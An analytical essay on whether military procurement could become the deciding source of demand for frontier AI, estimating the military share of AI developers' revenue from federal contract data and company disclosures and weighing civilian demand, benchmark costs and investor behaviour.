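# Would transformative AI find a market if its main uses were military? Demand, incentives and general systems

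## What is the claim that military demand could decide the future of advanced AI?

Private companies build today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They fund each new generation with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers to come. According to the military-demand argument, most businesses and consumers may come to find existing systems good enough and stop caring about further improvement. Armed forces would keep paying for better systems because they fear that a rival will have them first. Military money could then determine whether anyone builds the next generation and what it is like.

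AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls it the "quintessential" example. But its history is unusual for a dual-use technology. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) compare it with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb, and private power stations became possible only with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In AI, private firms lead from an early stage, while they are still finding out what the technology can do. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), private investment in AI overtook public investment around 2018–19, and it has hugely outpaced public investment since.

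The military currently depends on companies for AI. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) lags far behind the commercial sector in adopting AI and needs that sector's help to catch up quickly. Anyone who thinks military demand could decide the future of AI is predicting that this dependence will change.

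### Transformative, general and narrow

The phrase "advanced AI" covers two ideas that this argument has to keep apart. One is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, under which any one of these is enough:

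- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, for about what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- AI-centred technology that is itself the main driver of the transition. His examples are surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Both definitions turn on what the AI does to the world. Its design does not come into them.

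The other idea is generality, which is a system's ability to do many different kinds of task, including tasks nobody specifically built it for. A narrow system does one task or a few related ones, such as recognising vehicles in drone video. Frontier models are the most capable general models available at a given time, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

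Transformative AI and AGI could each exist without the other. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that AI could reshape labour markets without reaching AGI, and that AGI could change rather little if firms were slow to use it. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to include systems that have their impact in only a few domains, such as machines that greatly expand surveillance by taking over the work of interpreting data. A military could therefore pay for transformative AI without paying for a general system.

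### Who the customers are

Gertz and Kilcrease sort the final customers for AI into four end markets.

Businesses are the first market, and industry insiders generally expect them to become the largest source of revenue. They buy AI to raise productivity or cut costs, at present mostly in software engineering and back-office work, and they pay comparatively high prices through recurring subscriptions. Developers earn money from consumers through small subscriptions, advertising, shopping links or the sale of their data, so they design consumer products to attract many users and keep them engaged. Governments buy AI to run their own offices and improve services to citizens. The fourth market is internal use, where a developer keeps a model to itself and profits indirectly. It might use the model to target advertisements better, trade shares or write code for the model's successor. The Chinese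 developer DeepSeek began as a side project of a quantitative trading firm.

This list has no separate entry for the military, which is part of the government market along with tax offices and city halls. Most government use looks much like business use, so a figure for government sales overstates military sales, perhaps by a lot. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, governments differ from other customers in having a monopoly on force and, in many countries, in wanting "sovereign" AI that does not depend on American suppliers.

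A developer that expects to use its next model internally, to speed up its own research or earn money in financial markets, has a motive to build it even without outside customers. So if civilian buyers lost interest entirely, development might still continue for reasons other than military demand.

### The argument in five premises

No single paper or forum post seems to make the whole argument. The account below reconstructs it from separate work on AI markets, defence procurement and arms races.

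1. Civilian customers may not pay for the most advanced capabilities.
2. Militaries will pay for them, because what counts for a military is being ahead of a rival.
3. Military money may therefore decide whether developers build the next generation of systems.
4. Whoever decides that also shapes what developers build.
5. This shaping is dangerous.

Premise 1 is about marginal willingness to pay, which is what a customer would pay for the next improvement, not what it pays in total. A law firm might spend heavily on a model that drafts contracts but pay nothing extra for one that also designs experiments. Gertz and Kilcrease describe how this could happen across the market. Within a few months of a leading model's release, somebody usually releases a better one, and somebody else gives away a model about as good as the original. Customers who are satisfied with the original's performance can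 then get it cheaply. Gertz and Kilcrease think it is very uncertain how many customers will settle for such "good enough" AI.

The second premise rests on a difference between civilian and military demand. A hospital benefits from a better diagnostic model regardless of what other hospitals use, while an air force that improves by 10% as its rival improves by 20% has fallen behind its rival. The difference is real but one of degree, since trading firms and litigators also care about being ahead. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists economic and military advantage as separate incentives for building systems that act with less supervision, but the economic incentive it describes is also competitive, because those who deploy more such systems than their competitors would probably make more profit.

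It is also unclear how much a lead would help in war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI on the battlefield would face many of the same difficulties that already make decisive victory between great powers so hard. If policymakers agreed, they would have only limited reason to rush. Much depends on whether they do agree, because premise 2 requires governments to fear falling behind, and they can do so even if the fear is unfounded.

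For premise 4, Gertz and Kilcrease make the general point that AI companies will shift their practices and development plans towards the customers they intend to serve. Military customers want unusual things. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, notes that the Pentagon routinely buys products that kill people, and that nobody expects ethical guard rails on a hand grenade. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) goes much further and separates "low-AGI", meaning commercial systems for the broad economy, from "high-AGI", which states would design for defence, intelligence and their own survival. It objects to the term "dual-use" because it implies one shared technology with two applications. This is more a proposed classification than a finding, and if commercial and military systems did separate so cleanly, military money would shape only the military systems.

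Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension. A buyer gets the terms it wants by being ready to walk away. In a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, the buyer can set terms as well as prices because the seller has nowhere else to go. But a military that dreads falling behind cannot easily walk away either, at least if only one company can supply what it wants. So the more firmly one believes premise 2, the less obvious it is that the military would dictate terms. It would regain its leverage if several developers competed for the same contract.

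Premise 5 does not follow from the other four. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments to be even more cautious customers than businesses. They expect governments not to tolerate unpredictable systems in military settings, and to be more likely than other customers to consider catastrophic risks. They also warn that a government may press companies to relax or remove safeguards against misuse. Bego (2026), writing for the London institute Chatham House, sees a risk that commercial AI firms and defence ministries will grow into a "powerful tech-military complex". Bego also suggests that the same rise in defence spending could help smaller countries catch up. Whether a military customer makes AI more dangerous depends on which of these effects is larger and which military is buying.

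### Most of the money, or the last of it

Premise 3 can mean two things. In the total version, militaries provide most of the revenue. In the marginal version, they provide little of it, but developers would not build the next generation without their payments.

Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to build, and the developer goes ahead only if customers will pay at least $10 billion more for it than they would have paid for the existing model. The figures below are invented.

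| Case | Civilian customers would pay | Military would pay | Military share | Does the developer build without military money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | $9 billion | 75% | No |
| B | $9.5 billion | $1 billion | about 10% | No |
| C | $20 billion | $1 billion | about 5% | Yes |
| D | $11 billion | $14 billion | 56% | Yes |

Case A is the total version of the claim, and case B is the marginal version. Cases B and C have the same military budget but very different consequences. In case D, the military pays more than everyone else combined, but the model would exist without that money.

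The military's share of a company's total revenue can be even smaller. If civilian customers in case B also pay $60 billion for older models, as they would anyway, the military accounts for about 1.4% of all revenue and is still pivotal. Evidence that defence contracts make up a small share of an AI company's income is therefore strong evidence against the total version but very little evidence against the marginal one. Testing the marginal version requires knowing what civilians would pay for the next step and how close that is to the cost.

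This makes the marginal version hard to refute, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it. In case B, payments exceed the cost by only half a billion dollars, so losing any customer who pays more than that would leave the cost uncovered. A group of banks spending $1 billion would therefore have the same claim to be deciding the future of AI as the military. The military has a special role only if it is also a single large buyer, knows its money is decisive, and is prepared to use that leverage.

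Developers build based on the revenue they expect, and Gertz and Kilcrease note that capital markets have so far been willing to cover large losses. Investor documents for the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI project profits only in 2028 and 2030. As long as investors expect civilian customers in the future, weak civilian demand today need not make another buyer, such as the military, decisive.

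That belief could turn out to be wrong. In Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?*, a preview of 2026, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says that if AI companies' commercial opportunities evaporate and they risk going bust, reliable government funding could win over chief executives who would otherwise hesitate. This is close to the marginal version of the claim. But the article is about the Pentagon picking up technology and talent at bargain prices, and a buyer looking for bargains would not obviously pay for the next frontier model. The other experts were also somewhat less gloomy. Michael Groen, Shanahan's successor, would not call the situation a bubble, and Joshua Wallin of CNAS expected the number of companies to shrink, with talent the asset most worth salvaging.

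### Landau-Taylor's route to the same place

A better-known claim predicts a military-led future for AI even without a slump in civilian demand. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) addresses the campaigners who fear that AI will wipe out humanity and who lobby governments to slow it down. Landau-Taylor argues that if they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate the technology to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years. The same research would move from companies to the state, most likely through the military and with many of the same researchers.

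His evidence is mainly the campaigners' own record. Their warnings helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and people from their circles funded or founded other leading developers, so he expects warnings to have the same effect on officials. He does not think AGI is near, and his forecast does not require it to be, because in his account the government acts on what it believes. His argument therefore needs something like premise 2 but not premise 1.

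The hundred-year pattern is the weak point, since Landau-Taylor asserts it more than he shows it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would take over AI research, lists electricity, steel, explosives and computing as counterexamples. All are essential to armies, yet the government is a "mere customer" for them and often not the largest. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner and a fair one to Landau-Taylor. It weakens the five-premise argument less, because the government can be a mere customer for steel only while many others want it, and under premise 1 the other buyers of AI have dropped out.

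In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Ruttan (2006) gives the historical pattern some support. He found that military procurement had been an important source of new technology across much of American industry, but he thought it unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war. Even the historical finding is disputed, as a *Review article* on the book judged the research too casual to support its conclusions.

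### The opposite inference

Premise 1 can also lead to a different conclusion, that a private firm with only military customers might have little reason to build a general system. *Keep the Future Human* says companies build general systems because the potential reward is so large, since a firm with such a system can try to sell to every sector at once instead of choosing one. OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", describes a product for the whole labour market. Without the civilian sectors, that reward would disappear, and the firm might do better selling its military customers the drone-video software they ordered. Such a market could still produce transformative AI of Karnofsky's third kind, in the form of weapons or surveillance.

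This inference is a serious problem for case A, where civilian customers have mostly gone. It applies less to case B, where they still supply $9.5 billion of the $10.5 billion. Nearly all of the commercial reason to build a general system remains, and the military is paying to complete a system that civilian demand has largely justified.

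## How much of the demand for AI today is military?

Based on public figures, direct sales to armed forces make up between 0.2% and 3% of the leading AI developers' revenue. The range is wide because the figures count different things over different periods. The largest figure cited, $91.8 billion in US government AI contracts, is mostly money not yet committed.

### What the developers earn

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which is a rate of earning rather than a year's income. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that the company calculates such figures by combining revenue from active subscriptions over a month or a quarter with a yearly projection of usage-based sales, extrapolated from recent use.

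That rate had barely moved in two months, although sales had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. It was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) links the slow growth in autumn to the weak reception of the company's newest model.

Anthropic's revenue is easier to establish because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the latest rate, it would take in $68 billion a year. The quarter ended in September, before OpenAI's flat months, so we can't tell from these figures whether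 customers were moving from one company to the other.

The two totals are also not quite comparable. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that when a customer buys Anthropic's model, Claude, through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share. In September, several outlets had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the $20 billion gap to the same accounting choice. Somebody had adjusted the higher figure to count partners' sales in full. Counted the same way, the two companies' revenues may be about the same.

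Most of this money comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in mid-2026, with 80% of it from enterprise customers. Both developers' totals include government sales, so neither is purely civilian.

### What the US government has committed

A government contract has a ceiling, which is the most the government could pay under it, and an obligation, which is the money the government has committed so far. If an agency signed a contract with a ceiling of $100 million, its supplier could truthfully announce a $100 million contract even if the agency placed one order for $5 million and never placed another.

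The fullest public count of US federal AI contracts comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched the descriptions of new federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, less than 8% of their combined ceiling of $91.8 billion. Most of that ceiling is in contracts that price each order separately, so the rest of the money depends on orders that agencies may never place.

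The Pentagon accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%, of the potential value of the AI contracts. Its share of the number of contracts was smaller, at 1,319 of 1,743, or 76%. The Department of Health and Human Services was a distant second by number, and its contracts had a potential value of only $138 million.

The $7.2 billion covers about two and a half years. Spread evenly, that is $2.9 billion a year, although the true annual figure was probably lower at the start of the period and higher at the end.

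The same three researchers report inconsistent base figures for this spending, which affects how fast it appears to have grown. In a follow-up article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) wrote that obligations grew by 966% between 2024 and 2026, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. Growth from $355 million would be about 1,930%. Growth from $675 million, the base in their original article, would be 967%, which matches apart from rounding. The $355 million appears to have been copied from the wrong series, since the original article gives it as the potential value of contracts in the 2022 count. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a third piece by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, again gives $675 million.

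The corrected growth rate is still rough, because the 2024 count covers about 20 months of new contracts and the 2026 count covers about 30. The original article also lists 657 Pentagon contracts for 2024, but that batch contained only 489 contracts from all agencies, so at least some of the 2024 figures seem to also include the earlier batch.

Searching contract descriptions for a keyword can both undercount and overcount AI spending. The search misses a drone with AI on board if its description doesn't mention AI, but counts the full value of a consulting contract that does. The choice of category can also change the total greatly. Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, while the Brookings search found AI contracts worth at most $355 million from October 2016 to January 2022. Much of the $53 billion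 presumably paid for ordinary computing, but some of that computing may now run AI.

Most of the $7.2 billion goes to firms that don't build frontier models. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. These firms mostly build software for government agencies, advise them or fit other companies' technology into the agencies' systems. Some of the money may reach OpenAI or its competitors when a contractor pays to use their models.

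### Why most federal AI spending is military and most AI spending is civilian

Both statements are true because they describe shares of different totals. The Pentagon accounts for nearly all of the potential value of federal AI contracts, but the federal government is a small customer in the whole AI market.

Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide AI spending will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, up 44% from $1.75 trillion in 2025. Federal obligations of $2.9 billion a year are about 0.1% of the 2026 total. Even if the government spent all $91.8 billion of potential value in one year, the share would be 3.6%.

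About 54% of the worldwide total pays for infrastructure, 23% for services and 18% for software, according to Denford and colleagues. Much of the infrastructure spending is investment in data centres that companies hope customers will later pay to use. Spending on services and software is closer to what customers buy today, and it comes to roughly $1 trillion. Federal obligations are about 0.3% of that.

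Other countries' armed forces also buy AI, so the US figures alone do not show the military share of AI spending worldwide. But for most of that spending to be military, the world's armed forces would have to spend more than $1.26 trillion a year on AI, close to three times the total defence spending of European Union countries in 2025.

### The military share of one developer's revenue

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract, as Phillips recounts in *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security*. It was one of several awards of that size to AI developers. Take such a contract with a two-year term and a developer that earns as much as OpenAI does now:

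1. The ceiling is $200 million over two years, so the developer can receive at most $100 million a year on average.
2. The developer's annualised revenue is $50 billion, or $50,000 million.
3. $100 million divided by $50,000 million is 0.002, or 0.2%.

If the Pentagon used the whole ceiling in a single year, the share would be 0.4%. If it ordered less than the ceiling allows, the share would be below 0.2%.

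The result depends heavily on the date. In the quarter when the Pentagon awarded the contract, Anthropic earned $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion at an annual rate, and $100 million was 1.8% of that. A year later, the same $100 million would have been 0.15%, because the rest of the business had grown twelvefold.

A second estimate, for Anthropic, comes from the company's own revenue expectations. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which restricts its use in defence work. Anthropic sued, and its executives had to describe what it stood to lose. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public-sector sales,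 expected to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026.

Nolan's growth figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $19 billion at an annual rate. The Pentagon's $150 million was therefore about 0.8% of annualized revenue, and the whole public sector about 2.6%. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said less precisely that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk. Even $900 million would be under 3% of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of the year.

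| Military or government figure | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year, the average under a two-year $200 million ceiling | OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 ($50 billion) | 0.2% |
| The same $100 million | Anthropic's annualised revenue, third quarter of 2025 ($5.6 billion) | 1.8% |
| $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Anthropic's annualised revenue, first quarter of 2026 ($19 billion) | 0.8% |
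| $2.9 billion a year in US federal AI obligations | Worldwide AI spending, 2026 ($2.52 trillion) | 0.1% |

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, quotes a warning of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions but gives no figure for government sales. The March statements remain the most direct evidence. Anthropic made them while trying to persuade a court that it would suffer serious harm, so if they are wrong, they are probably too high.

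### What these shares leave out

Some military purchases never appear in a public list of contracts. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) describes Claude as the only frontier model then on the Pentagon's classified systems, though other developers may have taken on classified work since. In a separate statement, Anthropic wrote that it had built custom models for national security customers, and that defence and security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Intelligence agencies also have secret budgets, and a keyword search of public contracts would miss that spending.

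Resale also hides some military demand. If the Pentagon buys software from Palantir that runs on Claude, or reaches Claude through a cloud provider, the public record lists Palantir or the cloud provider as the seller. Anthropic receives the money but might not count it as a military sale. Defence contractors also buy AI for their own engineers, and part of that demand would disappear if the Pentagon stopped ordering weapons from them.

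Ramasamy's estimate is probably more complete than the public databases, because he could see the company's accounts, including classified contracts. It is unclear whether he counted sales through resellers.

These omissions would have to be very large to change the answer. For the military to supply 10% of OpenAI's revenue, it would have to pay $5 billion a year. That is fifty times the $100 million in the calculation above, and more than the US government commits each year under all the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found. Hidden purchases on that scale are possible, but the figures that developers have disclosed show no sign of them.

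The total version of the claim, in which militaries provide most of the money, is therefore false today by a wide margin. Shares of spending alone cannot settle the marginal version, but Anthropic's year offers some evidence on it. Denford and colleagues wrote in May that the designation had effectively ended the federal government's work with the company. Yet Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money to keep building. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing.

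The Pentagon appears to influence more AI spending than its own purchases. Rao estimated the government's actions could cost Anthropic "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, more than ten times the $150 million that Ramasamy attributed to Pentagon contracts. Most of the difference would come from other customers. Rao thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. Anthropic's revenue kept rising, so the worst did not happen, although revenue might have risen faster without the dispute.

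The military's small share could also grow. Ramasamy said that annual recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that Anthropic had projected multiple billions from that market within five years. But civilian revenue has also been growing very fast, and the military share will rise only if military sales grow faster.

### China and Europe

China is the largest gap in this comparison. Bego says the US and China lead the world in defence-technology investment, and she describes new domestic technology companies as vital to the Chinese government's plans for military AI. But she gives no figure for what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys, and without one it is impossible to say whether the military share of AI demand is higher in China or the US. The missing figure would probably not change the worldwide picture. Even if the PLA spent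 ten times as much as the US government commits under its AI contracts, that would be $29 billion a year, or a little over 1% of worldwide AI spending.

Any Chinese figure would also be hard to interpret, because a single company may serve both civilian and military customers. Anthropic says it gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese Military Companies. That was more than its Pentagon contract could have paid in an average year. But the listed firms were not necessarily using Claude for military work, so this revenue cannot be clearly classed as civilian or military.

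The available figures for Europe cover total defence spending and private investment, not purchases of AI. Bego reports that the EU spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what it spent a decade earlier, and that a growing share goes to new technologies, including AI. As an illustration, if 1% of this spending went to AI, the EU would be spending €3.8 billion a year on it, somewhat more than the US obligations above.

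Investment gives a firmer comparison, and in defence technology it is still about three times as high in the US as in all the European members of NATO combined. Europe is catching up from a low base. By some estimates, its venture-capital investment in dual-use AI rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025. It has the most deals of any major market, but few of the large late-stage deals that turn promising companies into big ones. Investors have put in all this money because they expect armies to buy later, so it should not be added to what armies already spend.

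### Can defence spending bring smaller AI industries to scale?

Bego suggests that military demand can help a wider technology sector grow. European start-ups often struggle to raise enough money to grow, and some move to the US or the Gulf to find it. A government that buys their products gives them revenue and makes them safer to invest in. Engineers and investors then gather around the defence firms, and other companies nearby can hire the same people and borrow their ideas. Companies in countries at war can also test a product at the front and change it quickly.

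The share calculation gives this argument some support. A contract worth $100 million a year is 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue, but it would double the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year from other customers. The military can therefore be a pivotal buyer for a small developer even if it hardly matters to the largest ones. Two of Europe's most valuable start-ups, Helsing in Germany and Tekever in Portugal, already work mainly in military AI.

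Bego's national examples are weaker evidence. Israel's AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one index, while the country is 29th by economic output and 97th by population. Many of its technology workers served in the armed forces, which may well have helped, but we can't tell from the ranking how much was due to military service and defence orders rather than good universities or foreign investment. South Korea has built a strong arms-export industry on its domestic military market. This shows how a defence industry can grow large, but is less useful for judging whether AI companies outside defence will follow. Ukraine's drone makers have learned quickly, but Bego herself warns against overstating how autonomous their products are. The AI mostly helps human pilots lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming.

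Her account also gives a reason for doubt. Governments are spending more on defence AI partly because they want "sovereign" systems of their own. If every government prefers its own national supplier, each supplier has a small home market and poor access to the others, which makes it hard to reach scale by selling the same product to many customers. Bego expects the market to fragment in this way. South Korea avoided the problem by exporting, which requires other countries to be willing to buy.

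How widely the argument applies depends on what "scale" means. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the US and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At present, defence money can help a smaller country build a successful maker of drone software or intelligence tools, but it is far from enough to build a competitor to the frontier developers. This is broadly consistent with Bego's view. She separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it and to find uses for it, and she expects smaller countries to do better in the last two.

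## Could civilian demand for the most capable systems turn out to be narrow?

Premise 1 concerns only civilian demand for the next, more capable model, so it can be true even if AI as a whole sells very well. That demand could be narrow for four reasons. Cheaper models may be good enough, organisations may change too slowly to need better ones, investors may stop paying for new models in advance, or developers and governments may keep dangerous capabilities off the market.

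"Narrow" here has to mean that total spending is small, because relatively few customers can pay enough to fund development. If 10,000 firms would each pay an extra $1 million for the next model, together they would cover a development cost of $10 billion, even if millions of other customers would pay nothing extra.

### Cheaper models become good enough

Two hypothetical firms each spend $50,000 a year on AI. One is an online shop whose model already sorts nearly all customer emails correctly. The other is an insurer that wants to move its old claims software into a modern programming language, but every model it has tried gets stuck halfway.

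The two firms look identical in a table of AI spending, but the shop would pay almost nothing extra for a smarter model, since it would put the same emails into the same folders. The insurer would otherwise have to pay engineers $400,000 for the job. If a better model could do it with $100,000 of human supervision, that model would be worth up to $300,000 to the insurer.

Anthropic sells to both kinds of customer. Its most capable model on general sale, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. For jobs like the shop's, the company suggests Haiku 5.5, a still simpler model.

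The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, agrees with most of this advice. He finds Fable no better than Opus for most purposes and worse for editing, so he keeps it for long or difficult tasks. Anthropic is steering customers towards its cheaper model, which is fairly good evidence that most of them don't need Fable, unless the company is short of computing power and wants to ration Fable.

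But a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Franzen gives average costs from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether AI-written code is good enough for a real software project to accept. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5 needed its maximum setting to reach nearly the same score, and cost $12.82. So a customer may buy the frontier model to save money, even if a less capable model can already do the task.

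The saving disappears if the customer sets the effort too high. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests, with a score of 65, but is slow, taking an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. He thinks it suits overnight jobs, such as checking software or searching legal documents, and that developers should use it only when cheaper models get stuck. If they do, frontier models will handle a small share of all tasks, though possibly the most valuable ones.

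### How much paid work is still unsolved?

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much freelance work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the index. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and works with little supervision, receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

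The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores allow a rough estimate of what the better model is worth. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each. In July, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. The table assumes that agents spent up to these limits and that the same limits applied in November.

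| Per 100 projects | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from the cheaper model, for $5,000 | 8.3 (Opus 4.8) | about 21 (Opus 5.5) |
| Accepted from the frontier model, for $15,000 | 16.1 (Fable 5) | 41.3 (Fable 5.2) |
| Extra accepted projects for the extra $10,000 | 7.8 | about 20 |
| Cost of each extra accepted project | about $1,280 | about $500 |

In July, each extra project from the frontier model cost more than twice what a freelancer would have charged, but by November, on these assumptions, it cost less. The frontier model had become worth its higher price even though the cheaper model had also improved. The real saving would be smaller, because someone has to check the failures too, and agents may succeed more often on lower-priced projects.

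The frontier model does not stay ahead for long, however. Opus 5.5 scored 21% in November, beating Fable 5's July score. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, so clients who waited about four months got better results at 40% of the token price. A developer can therefore charge extra for the most capable model only until a cheaper one matches it.

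The index also measures what agents can do, not what people buy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. That is bad news for developers hoping to sell replacements for staff today, but it also gives Epoch AI a reason to pay for a better model.

### Organisations adopt slowly

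A better model may do little for a customer with an unsolved problem if something else is holding up the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. One of their examples is that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

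Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with one year for discovery and nine for trials and approval. A model that halves the discovery time brings the drug to market six months sooner. The next model, which halves it again, saves only three more months. Each improvement is worth less to the drug company than the last until somebody finds a way to shorten the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work on shortening them, for instance by studying what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations. If such reforms succeed, demand for better models should rise.

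They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected frontier agents' research papers. If the chasm keeps growing, new models might be worth paying for in mathematics and programming but add little to a consultant's or a manager's work. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against this. Its projects include design and animation, which no computer can mark reliably, and scores on it have risen very fast.

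Kapoor and colleagues do not conclude that demand for frontier models will be narrow. Slow adoption mostly delays spending, but for a frontier developer a delay can mean a lost sale. A hospital that needs two years to reorganise its work around AI will probably buy whatever is cheap by then, and never pay the price of a new frontier model.

If civilian demand is narrow because organizations are slow to adopt AI, that gives little reason to expect the military to take over as the main customer. The Pentagon is also slow to adopt AI, and whatever slows hospitals is likely to slow it too. It might still pay for a system it cannot yet use properly, if only to keep up with a rival.

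### Investors retreat

Developers pay for a model long before its customers do, so investors can end a project that customers would have supported. Suppose a model costs $10 billion today and would bring in an extra $4 billion at the end of each of the next three years. Investors who want a return of 5% a year value those payments at about $10.9 billion and go ahead. If they become nervous and want 15%, they value the same payments at about $9.1 billion and refuse, even though customer demand hasn't changed. If a cheaper model catches up after two years, the payments total only $8 billion, and investors refuse at either rate.

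Bego describes how a retreat might happen. Throughout 2025 and early 2026, banks and analysts warned that AI looked like a bubble. The largest American computing companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and projections for 2026 reach $700 billion. Deutsche Bank estimated that the major AI companies would have to close a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028 to recover their investments. The war in Iran has added to the risk by threatening chip production and the Gulf states' willingness to keep investing.

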